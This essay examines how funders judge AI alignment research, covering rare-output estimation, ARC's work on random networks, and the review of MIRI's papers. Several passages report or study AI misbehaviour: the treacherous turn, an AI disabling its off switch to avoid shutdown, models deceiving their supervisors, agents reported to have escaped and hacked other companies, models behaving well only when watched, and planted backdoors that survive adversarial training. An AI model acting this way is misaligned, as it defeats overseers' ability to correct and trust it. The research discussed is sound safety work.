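Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found a way to compare such methods with the truth. They worked at ARC and used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the token with the highest score. The task is to estimate

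Pr(M(x) = t),

the probability that model M outputs a target token t when x is a random input from a stated distribution. There were eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, usually 256 per distribution. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many ordinary random samples, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average. The measured probabilities of the rarest targets are also imprecise. A one-in-a-billion token turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so chance can easily make its measured probability 50%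 too high or too low.

One family of methods, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) its probability under a new distribution, then

Pr(M(x) = t) = average over x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × [1 if M(x) = t, otherwise 0].

Suppose the model outputs the target only when two particular tokens appear in particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If the new distribution gives each token a probability of 1/2, a quarter of the inputs trigger the target. Each of these is weighted by (0.001/0.5)², or four millionths, and a quarter of four millionths is one millionth, which matches the true probability. A few dozen runs are enough for a fair estimate.

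The hard part is knowing which tokens to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods uses gradients to find tokens that tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens. Both have to find inputs that trigger the target, much as adversarial training does, and if they find none they return zero.

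The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need triggering inputs. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations (the numbers inside the network), and extrapolates from them. The main method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each input's final activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

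Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 will have a high first part and 6.6 a high second part, but probably none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 hits in 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent. If the second part is never high when the first one is, the true probability is zero, but QLD still returns one in 100 million. The parts can depend on each other in this way even if they are uncorrelated.

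Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
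| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Every method beat the constant guess, which stands for ordinary sampling, but none was accurate. The best result on the four-layer model was 1.48, about the penalty for an estimate eleven times too high or four times too low. QLD's advantage over the constant guess fell from 32% with one layer to 18% with four. Three tiny models can't establish a trend, but if the decline continued, QLD would have less of an advantage on large models.

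Wu and Hilton also gave QLD many more samples than the budget allowed. It improved, then levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling. Extra samples remove random error, so Wu and Hilton attributed the remaining error to the assumption that the two parts are independent. That assumption came from theory, and it failed this test on trained networks.

They still thought this kind of method was worth pursuing, and gave an example where importance sampling is hopeless. In it, a model computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so a search gives a probability estimate of zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible estimate, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

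Open Philanthropy agreed. In the guide, it preferred settings where brute-force sampling can supply the ground truth, as sampling did here, but its staff were more excited about improving activation extrapolation than the methods that had beaten it. They thought activation extrapolation might keep working for behaviour too rare or too complicated for a search to find. Its poor score didn't put them off, because the benchmark covers only events common enough to count by sampling.

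The experiment tested something much simpler than the failures people worry about. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas a dangerous plan would take a long series of outputs. They pointed out that one can define more complicated events formally, for instance by using a second model to classify whether the first model's code is buggy.

### ARC's move to untrained networks

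In 2025 ARC made outperforming random sampling its main goal. Before that, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), its researchers had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. The new goal let them compare a method's error and running time with sampling's, by experiment or by proof.

ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind the new goal, is only partly checkable. The conjecture is that a good enough method exists, so the failure of any one method doesn't refute it. The method must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means deducing a network's behaviour from its structure, without ever assuming that untried inputs resemble those already tried.

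Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough account of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the structural account connects those 100 inputs with the other million. To estimate 1 instead, the method needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This is the right approach for a network that might behave well only when someone is watching, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

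*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) met the standard for one kind of network, an untrained multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. In an MLP, every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The paper's method starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates the average and spread of the neurons in the first layer, how they vary together, and some finer statistics. It then uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and repeats this up to the output, without running the network.

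For a network n neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their method takes time proportional to only n/ε² when the depth is fixed and ε is small enough, so it is n times faster. The theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width, and it assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial, which neurons in practical networks usually don't. So they also ran an experiment with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and a standard non-polynomial function. Their algorithms beat sampling over amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

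The advantage was larger for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples would take. With the arithmetic needed for a million samples, it might therefore estimate the probability of a one-in-100-million event. But the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

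ARC's method doesn't yet work on trained networks. It starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make other departures matter more. ARC compares its position to having part of the base case of a proof by induction, with a much harder inductive step to come. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but these are also for random networks.

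Open Philanthropy had asked theorists to start with toy models and move to language models quickly. ARC worked in the opposite order. In 2024 its theory-based method did worse than importance sampling on trained language models, and in 2026 a method based on its theory did better than ordinary sampling on untrained networks. Starting with untrained networks makes sense because every network begins with random weights. But whatever makes an AI dangerous would have to come from training, so success on random networks is not yet evidence that the method can find it. The ARC researcher who described the agenda in 2026 proposed an informal test of the part that deals with learned structure, writing that it "will be a huge red flag" if ARC keeps failing to solve even toy examples.

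Other researchers continued to work on language models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticised how the 2024 benchmark was scored. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody could do that for a model in use, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

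Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize low estimates than high ones. They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-100-million event can be split into eight steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. With roughly equal penalties, their method beat all the older ones they tested on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for low estimates, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to estimate too high. The best method therefore depended on how the user weighted the two kinds of error, even when billions of samples were used to establish the true probabilities.

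### Whether failures will show up in time

All this assumes that the failure in question can occur in a stand-in. Some failures may occur only in an AI that understands its situation well and can act on a long plan. Dewey was fairly sure that some would not appear in early advanced systems. He had in mind the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

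Yudkowsky had a different reason for not waiting for experiments, which he illustrated with the example of an off switch in an email sent before the 2016 reviews. Soares later published part of the email. An AI that expects to score 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which means changing the AI's goals so that it expects the same score either way. But the AI would then have no reason to keep the switch working.

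Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of progress, because people who knew it would no longer approach the problem unprepared. He expected researchers first to recognise such a problem, then to solve it for an idealised AI with unlimited computing power, and only much later to find a version that worked with real machine learning. He thought the techniques that eventually proved usable would probably have "very simple cores" that a reviewer would think anyone could have come up with. He took complicated mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject, and he expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly and from the simpler parts of their solutions.

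If he was right, a funder who waits for experimental results will miss the stage at which theory is most useful. The off switch example gives his view some support, since anyone can find the flaw in indifference on paper. But a simple idea can be tested soon after it is proposed. The core of double Q-learning fits in a paragraph, and researchers could try it on working systems. Simplicity also makes it harder for a funder to judge an idea by reading it. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted that they could pick out the useful proposals on such topics, which gave them more reason to want experiments.

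Dewey thought it unlikely that all the failures would come late. If not knowing how an AI should reason exposed its designers to many unknown problems, he expected some of them to cause trouble in earlier systems. Researchers who cared about alignment could then notice these problems and work on the missing theory. For example, if there were ten such problems, each with an independent 20% chance of showing up early, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did.

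With the same numbers, eight of the ten problems stay hidden on average, so the argument works only if the early failures teach researchers something about the rest. The problems must also be fairly independent, because if all ten appear only when an AI can overpower its developers, they will all appear late. Dewey accepted that the early failures might be too rare, come too late, or show too vaguely that theory is needed. He was also unsure how researchers who weren't thinking about alignment would respond, and considered getting more researchers to think about it one of the most valuable tasks at the time.

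The experiments so far support the first half of his answer. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy could cite several studies in which language models appeared to deceive their human supervisors without being prompted to. The staff noted that the inputs in such studies were still somewhat artificial, and they wanted researchers to measure whether the models were "just role-playing". The OpenAI agents that escaped in May 2026 and hacked other companies were not in a contrived scenario. These failures happened while people could still see them and respond.

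The reported failures concern what AI systems pursue and whether they obey, and it is not obvious that a theory of logical uncertainty or self-reference would have prevented any of them. By Dewey's reasoning, this is evidence against highly reliable agent design, because if its absence caused many problems, some should have appeared by now. The evidence is weak, since nobody knows the full cause of most of these failures.

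Experiments have revealed least about failures that an AI hides, since good behaviour in tests can't rule them out. Wu and Hilton suggested applying their kind of estimate to these failures. A developer would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the AI might encounter in use, then estimate the chance of catastrophe over that distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the AI couldn't satisfy it by accident.

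Researchers could test this by planting a backdoor in a model as a stand-in for the failure. Open Philanthropy's guide compares backdoored models to a "challenge trial", and it cites a study in which adversarial training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes made them worse. A backdoor could also let researchers calculate the probability of events far too rare to sample, without running the model. If the trigger is four particular tokens in fixed places, and every token in a vocabulary of 48,262 is equally likely, the trigger will appear about once in five billion billion inputs. The model might also react to near misses, which would make the true probability of the failure higher. Researchers would still not know whether a goal that arose by itself in training would leave the same traces in a network as a planted backdoor.

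## Expert opinion as evidence of relevance

When no experiment can yet show whether a theory matters, a funder can ask good researchers whether they find it promising. Their answers are evidence only if researchers are more likely to endorse a theory that matters than one that doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of able researchers would endorse a theory that turns out to be relevant, and 10% would endorse one that doesn't. Each refusal to endorse multiplies the odds of relevance by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, while each endorsement multiplies them by 3. If the odds start even, four independent refusals lower the chance of relevance to 27%, and a single endorsement after that raises it to 52%. If the four researchers who refused had taken their view from the same colleague, their refusals would count as one and would lower the chance from 50% to only 44%.

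These figures are evidence of relevance only if the researchers understand the theory and know what it is for. Somebody who has never read it will not endorse it whether or not it is relevant, so a funder can learn nothing from that person's lack of endorsement. The researchers must also be judging relevance, since a logician can tell whether a proof is new and difficult without knowing whether it bears on trained networks.

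### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI's research did not fit into any single academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy knew few people who clearly had the background to judge it. The staff therefore organised something like a small study of five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part, and the staff also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers.

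| Result | Outside reviews | Reviews by advisers or staff | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem-prover paper | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The paper on unbounded delays | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed logical induction, which MIRI had asked the staff to keep confidential. The table adds up to 17 reviews, and Open Philanthropy published nine of them. It released reviews only of the three finished papers, and one adviser didn't give permission. (The eight outsiders produced seven reviews, so two of them presumably wrote one together.)

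The outside reviewers and the advisers filled in different forms, which Open Philanthropy published with the reviews. The outside reviewers named other people working on similar questions, assessed the argument, and estimated how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Their form included an example of the kind of estimate the staff wanted: a graduate student could make comparable progress in about a month. Its question about significance covered only whether the results shed light on how to reason well when you can't work out every consequence of what you know.

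On the advisers' form, comments on novelty and difficulty were optional and significance was "most important". Advisers explained how MIRI connected the work to AI risk, then said whether they thought the obstacle it addressed was real, how much the results would help if it was, and how promising the work seemed compared with other approaches to safety. An adviser could therefore say that a paper answered its question well but that the question didn't matter. One came close, describing the theorem-prover paper as a meaningful step towards overcoming an obstacle that practical AI systems probably wouldn't face.

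Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance, and spoke many times with MIRI's staff. After the reviews came in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss them.

### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy summarised the verdict on the work's quality as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Opinions of "Optimal Predictors" were very mixed. The theorem-prover paper was the clear exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. An adviser who also reviewed it thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

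The staff also asked the advisers how much research the five results represented in total. The advisers said it was roughly what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They stressed the lack of a supervisor because they expected a supervised student to get substantially more done in that time.

The advisers were assessing five selected results, so their comparison with one student's work doesn't measure everything MIRI produced with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015. That would be a terrible price for one student's work, but Soares later counted ten papers on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The comparison also concerns the effort needed to reach a result, which can differ a lot from the result's worth.

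The reviewers seem to have judged effort fairly well. One thought a competent student could derive the main results of the delays paper in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. Soares said afterwards that MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week (it needed clarifications later). He argued that the impressive step had come earlier, when Scott Garrabrant noticed that two natural ways of reasoning about unproved statements were hard to combine. Reviewers can't easily tell how hard a problem was to notice once they have been shown it.

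The four published ratings of relevance were all lukewarm or worse. One adviser rated the theorem-prover paper "fairly typical" and another rated it "less promising than usual". The advisers on the other two papers each hesitated between "less promising than usual" and "no special claim to relevance". Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers. The staff thought this might be because he understood the problem better, and they cited that possibility as a reason to doubt their own assessment.

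### What the sample left out

MIRI's selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy had asked for that. A larger grant would have paid for more researchers, and Open Philanthropy wanted to know what another recruit might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano, now one of the judges, might have worked on with MIRI. These were good reasons, but they made the sample better evidence of what a new recruit might produce than of the quality of MIRI's best work.

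MIRI had also offered a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns players who learn to predict one another. Each player has to treat the others' real strategies as possible from the start, which is hard when every strategy depends on predictions about the others. Soares thought the paper would impress reviewers more than the theorem-prover paper or "Optimal Predictors", and put the chance of a good outside review at 40% or more. Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the staff's other criteria. A guess is that the rule about conflicts of interest may have excluded it, since the paper drew on earlier work with Christiano.

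The staff also had "Inductive Coherence" and the delays paper reviewed separately, although Soares counted them as one result. No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, which grew out of the two papers.

Including these results might well have improved the verdict on quality, but it would have improved the verdict on relevance less, because the outside reviewers weren't asked about AI risk. Their opinions can show whether MIRI did good mathematics and, to some extent, whether it picked good questions about reasoning. Almost all the evidence on whether the mathematics would make AI safer came from four advisers and Dewey.

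The advisers were candid about how much they had to guess. In the reviews Open Philanthropy published, both advisers on the theorem-prover paper wrote that they were not well qualified to assess its technical merit. The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" found no argument in the paper connecting it to safety, and thought it "very possible" that the review had misjudged the result. The adviser on the delays paper had to speculate about why MIRI cared, then added another reason after talking to other reviewers. That conversation probably improved the review, but it also means the advisers' opinions were not fully independent.

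### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them and to say which outcomes should count as informative. Soares warned that his probabilities were rough. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviews with what the reviewers wrote. The descriptions in the last column are interpretations, since nobody asked the reviewers to choose among "good", "meh" and "bad".

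| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% | One good |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two meh |
| Unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two bad |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, unpublished |

If the five published outside reviews are treated as independent, Soares's forecasts gave this set of outcomes a probability of 0.10 × 0.60² × 0.35², or about 1 in 227. Giving each verdict a one-in-three chance would have produced 1 in 243, so his forecasts did hardly better than uninformed guessing, almost entirely because of the theorem-prover paper. Without that paper, the probability would have been about 1 in 23 under his forecasts and 1 in 81 under uninformed guessing.

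His descriptions of what reviewers would say were more accurate than his percentages. He expected people to find "Inductive Coherence" correct and fairly well written, but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what it was for. He also predicted that reviewers of the delays paper would complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from the established theory of online learning, and one did, at length. But he said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called that paper's result incorrect, and one reviewer found several problems in the proofs and wrote that the validity of the results could not be established, though the reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired.

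He also predicted the advisers' doubts about relevance. He gave the theorem-prover paper a 55% chance of being rated "bad" and a 30% chance of "meh". He gave "Inductive Coherence" 45% and 35%, and expected the delays paper to do about as well. The published ratings all fit either "bad" or "meh".

Correct predictions of this kind can weaken the evidence they predict. MIRI had told the staff that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If unimpressed reviews were equally likely in both cases, the staff could not use them to judge whether MIRI had made progress. But by the same reasoning, the favourable review of the theorem-prover paper should have counted for a lot, because MIRI had thought it so unlikely. A funder who accepted Soares's forecasts should have thought somewhat better of MIRI's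 technical ability after the outside reviews, but been no surer of its relevance.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged the warning on its grant page but saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. Soares later said the staff had misunderstood him. He had meant that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, whoever read them. The staff thought he meant that only the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and then put significant weight on what the advisers wrote.

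More discussion was supposed to remedy reviewers' lack of understanding, and Dewey had 100 hours of it. In an online exchange with Soares, one sceptic argued that the review had given MIRI an unusually fair hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. The sceptic wrote that blaming the poor result on a lack of understanding made MIRI look less like a research group than a mystical tradition. If MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey, he thought it had little hope of forming the partnerships it needed with the wider AI community. Soares blamed himself for much of the failure. For a long time he had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which specific disasters the research would prevent, although MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Dewey's draft write-up, halfway through the discussions, revealed many misunderstandings. The 100 hours are therefore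 weaker evidence than they sound, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers only needed more time.

### Few advocates

In his 2017 essay, Dewey built a broader argument on the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm. He would have expected more AI researchers to champion highly reliable agent design if it were very promising. The lack of such support made him think the work was less likely to be good basic science, which a reasonable number of outsiders should recognise even in an unfamiliar style. He also thought it was less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017, because researchers working on such systems would have found an applicable theory interesting.

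Dewey considered whether researchers were put off by MIRI itself, which stood outside academia and wrote in an unusual way. His best evidence against this was that other topics MIRI had proposed did attract researchers. Staff and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, were publishing on how to specify what an AI should value and how to keep it open to correction. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work. If dislike of MIRI explained the lack of interest, it should have reduced interest in those topics too. Dewey also pointed out that the reviewers had described the papers' aims thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, which people seldom do when they dismiss an author out of hand.

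Dewey was only moderately confident that social factors hadn't swayed the outside reviewers. He trusted the advisers much more, and called their assessment probably the biggest piece of evidence on this point. So the argument from the field's indifference rested largely on the same four people as the 2016 review. One commenter, who had spent four years in machine learning, thought the field's reaction was very weak evidence because most researchers had never come across the work. That is a serious objection to treating everyone who didn't become an advocate as evidence, though it doesn't affect the evidence from people who had read the papers.

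The best counterexample is Dewey's own view of MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. He was "pretty sure" this work was a very significant step forward for philosophy, based mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and on the lack of good objections. Far fewer philosophers had taken it up than he would have expected for work of that quality, but he kept his high opinion and attributed the low uptake to social dynamics and poor communication.

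Dewey thought he could treat the two cases differently because he knew of no comparable group of experts who had studied the rest of highly reliable agent design and been impressed. That distinction is reasonable, but decision theory is one of the programme's own topics, so in part of the field he was judging, the small number of advocates had been a poor guide to quality. It might still have been a fair guide to relevance, since he praised the decision theory as philosophy and didn't claim that it would help anyone build a safe AI.

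Expert opinion also counted in MIRI's favour. Dewey considered MIRI's researchers thoughtful, and they had been among the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He thought it would be a mistake to assign, say, only a 1% chance that their view of the research was more accurate than his. Their confidence raised the lowest probability he was willing to assign, so his final figure of 10% included some deference to them.

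### One enthusiastic reviewer

Later in 2017 the staff found the kind of expert Dewey had said was missing. Open Philanthropy reported a "very positive" review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it didn't name. This person was interested in AI safety, at least one close adviser rated them as outstanding, and the machine learning community generally agreed with that rating. The staff had previously found nobody who met all three criteria to a similar extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical research.

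The criteria describe the reviewer but not the reviewer's reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer admired logical induction as mathematics, expected it to help with trained networks, or both. Open Philanthropy introduced the review by recalling its trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's work, which suggests that technical quality was the main issue. But the 2016 outsiders had been chosen for their technical expertise, whereas this reviewer also cared about safety and so had some basis for an opinion on relevance.

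The staff now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work. But the balance of their advisers' opinions and arguments still left them sceptical. Dewey's 10% is also a nontrivial chance, so the review may have made the staff more confident in a figure like his without raising it.

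With the invented numbers from the start of this section, one endorsement outweighs four refusals. Open Philanthropy didn't go that far, and said it would not generally make a comparable grant based on such a review alone. The sceptic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition had bet $1,000 at even odds that the next assessment of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He conceded after Open Philanthropy increased its grant, and the winner directed the money to MIRI.

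### When the judges doubt themselves

By 2025 the staff were stating such difficulties in advance. In its guide to research areas, Open Philanthropy warned three times that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The warnings cover networks designed to be more transparent, conceptual work on the risks of AI and the nature of agency, and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. There is no such warning for the theory of inductive biases, or for estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internals. The warnings were therefore not an admission that the staff couldn't judge theory. One of them covers the design of transparent networks, which is engineering, and theorists who could test their claims on real networks had given the staff something other than taste to judge by.

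The staff set a high bar for funding in all three areas. This saves money, but it improves the selection only if higher-scoring proposals are more likely to be useful. Suppose ten of 100 proposals are useful and the judges can't tell which. Funding the five with the highest scores will produce half a useful project on average, and funding 50 will produce five, so the expected share of useful projects is 10% either way.

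The guide included two ways to handle this problem. For work on agency, the staff asked for a strong record of progress in philosophically challenging fields, so they could judge the applicant even when they couldn't judge the idea. They had similarly relied on the reviewer's reputation in 2017. For new agendas, they expected to consider grants of three or six months for applicants to develop their plans and discuss them with advisers. Such a grant lets a funder learn more before committing to a full project.

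*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how well experts judge safety research before anyone has done it. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

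Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal. Agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance, and 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. To build a test for AI models, they kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other experts would agree with that researcher 77% of the time.

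How often judges agree doesn't directly measure how often they are right. Two judges who each pick the better proposal 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. If both are right only 62% of the time, they will agree in 53%. Low agreement is therefore compatible with some skill, and a funder could benefit from averaging several opinions. But judges can also agree because they share a prejudice, and no later results showed which of these proposals deserved to win.

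AI models did worse than the researchers. The best one tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models often gave a proposal too much credit for answering the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Grant evaluators could make a similar mistake if they rewarded applicants for matching the wording of a call for proposals.

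The task becomes much easier when experiments supply a score, as *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) shows. Sherburn gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and let them choose which experiments to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power. But someone else had chosen the problems, whereas a funder considering alignment theory has to decide whether the problem is worth solving.

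A third benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compares models' research ideas with the papers that human researchers later published. It cautions that agreement with what a community chooses to pursue does not measure scientific merit, and that an idea nobody took up could still have been valuable. The same caution applies to Dewey's argument about advocates.

The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study judged only proposals for experiments, so their 53% can't be applied to theory. Theory may well be harder to judge, because there are fewer results to compare it with. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably help, but Dewey spent 600 times as long on MIRI's agenda and still wrote, when he published his conclusions, that some of them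 were very likely mistaken and that he didn't know which.

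## Who set the tests

Most of the tests are older than the grants. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, two of the four technical advisers in the 2016 review, had argued with MIRI about its strategy in 2013. Holden Karnofsky, one of the three people who judged the grant, had published his own objections in 2012.

### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Karnofsky was already worried about relevance in an exchange GiveWell (2011) published. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), wanted more research on safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Tallinn granted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

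Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. The institute wanted a theory that would let designers give an extremely powerful AI a "Friendly" goal, one reasonably in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky thought such a theory would most likely prove irrelevant. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

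Much of Karnofsky's case depended on the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. In ordinary software, programmers can keep the calculation and leave out the action, and Karnofsky expected the same of most advanced AI. People could then use the tool to work out how to build a safe agent, and test goals by experiment before giving them to an agent. He thought this might make all earlier theory moot.

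Dewey's 2017 argument had the same form, but it relied on AI learning from humans instead of on tools. Karnofsky's alternative of building tools has held up poorly, since companies now build AI agents on purpose. He had considered that people might build agents to gain power quickly, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would stop to use a theory of Friendliness.

Karnofsky also objected to relying on a theory without testing it. Even if the institute had a formal argument for the safety of its AI, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. Switching the AI on would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had pointed out that cryptographers still publish proofs of security that turn out to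 be wrong or to use a faulty definition of security. Karnofsky wanted experiments before anyone staked the world on a theory. Open Philanthropy later set a stricter standard in its 2025 guide, asking for experiments before anyone relied on a theory even to explain a language model.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Its supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he said clear statements from them supporting the theory would shift his views somewhat. By 2017 the staff were looking for a much more relevant kind of endorser, an outstanding machine learning researcher who cared about safety.

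In his critique, Karnofsky compared the theory with software in general, including Siri and the quiz-playing program Watson, but did not address how it related to trained networks. The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

### The 2013 meeting

Karnofsky brought Steinhardt and Amodei to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser of MIRI on October 27, 2013. MIRI (2014) lists Steinhardt as a graduate student in computer science at Stanford and Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), begins with Karnofsky saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed to them. So he knew what two of his future advisers thought of MIRI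 long before he asked them to review its papers.

The record is fairly trustworthy about who disagreed about what. Steinhardt drafted a summary, Yudkowsky rewrote his own side of it, and MIRI published it once all five participants were happy with it. MIRI also edited and paraphrased the transcript, so the transcript's exact wording matters less.

The longest argument was about guarantees. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that approaches based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees exactly as stated. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel had all gone well, he would trust the next one. But he thought such guarantees would not cover an AI that became far more powerful than it was in testing, because it would no longer be drawing from the same barrel.

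His example was an AI that makes people happy only because it has no other way to produce smiles. Its programmers see 10,000 good results. Once the AI is powerful enough to cover the world with artificial smiling faces, it does that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible, because an AI that confused happiness with a smiley face would not understand the world well enough to become powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI, since they knew how it behaved but not what its goal was.

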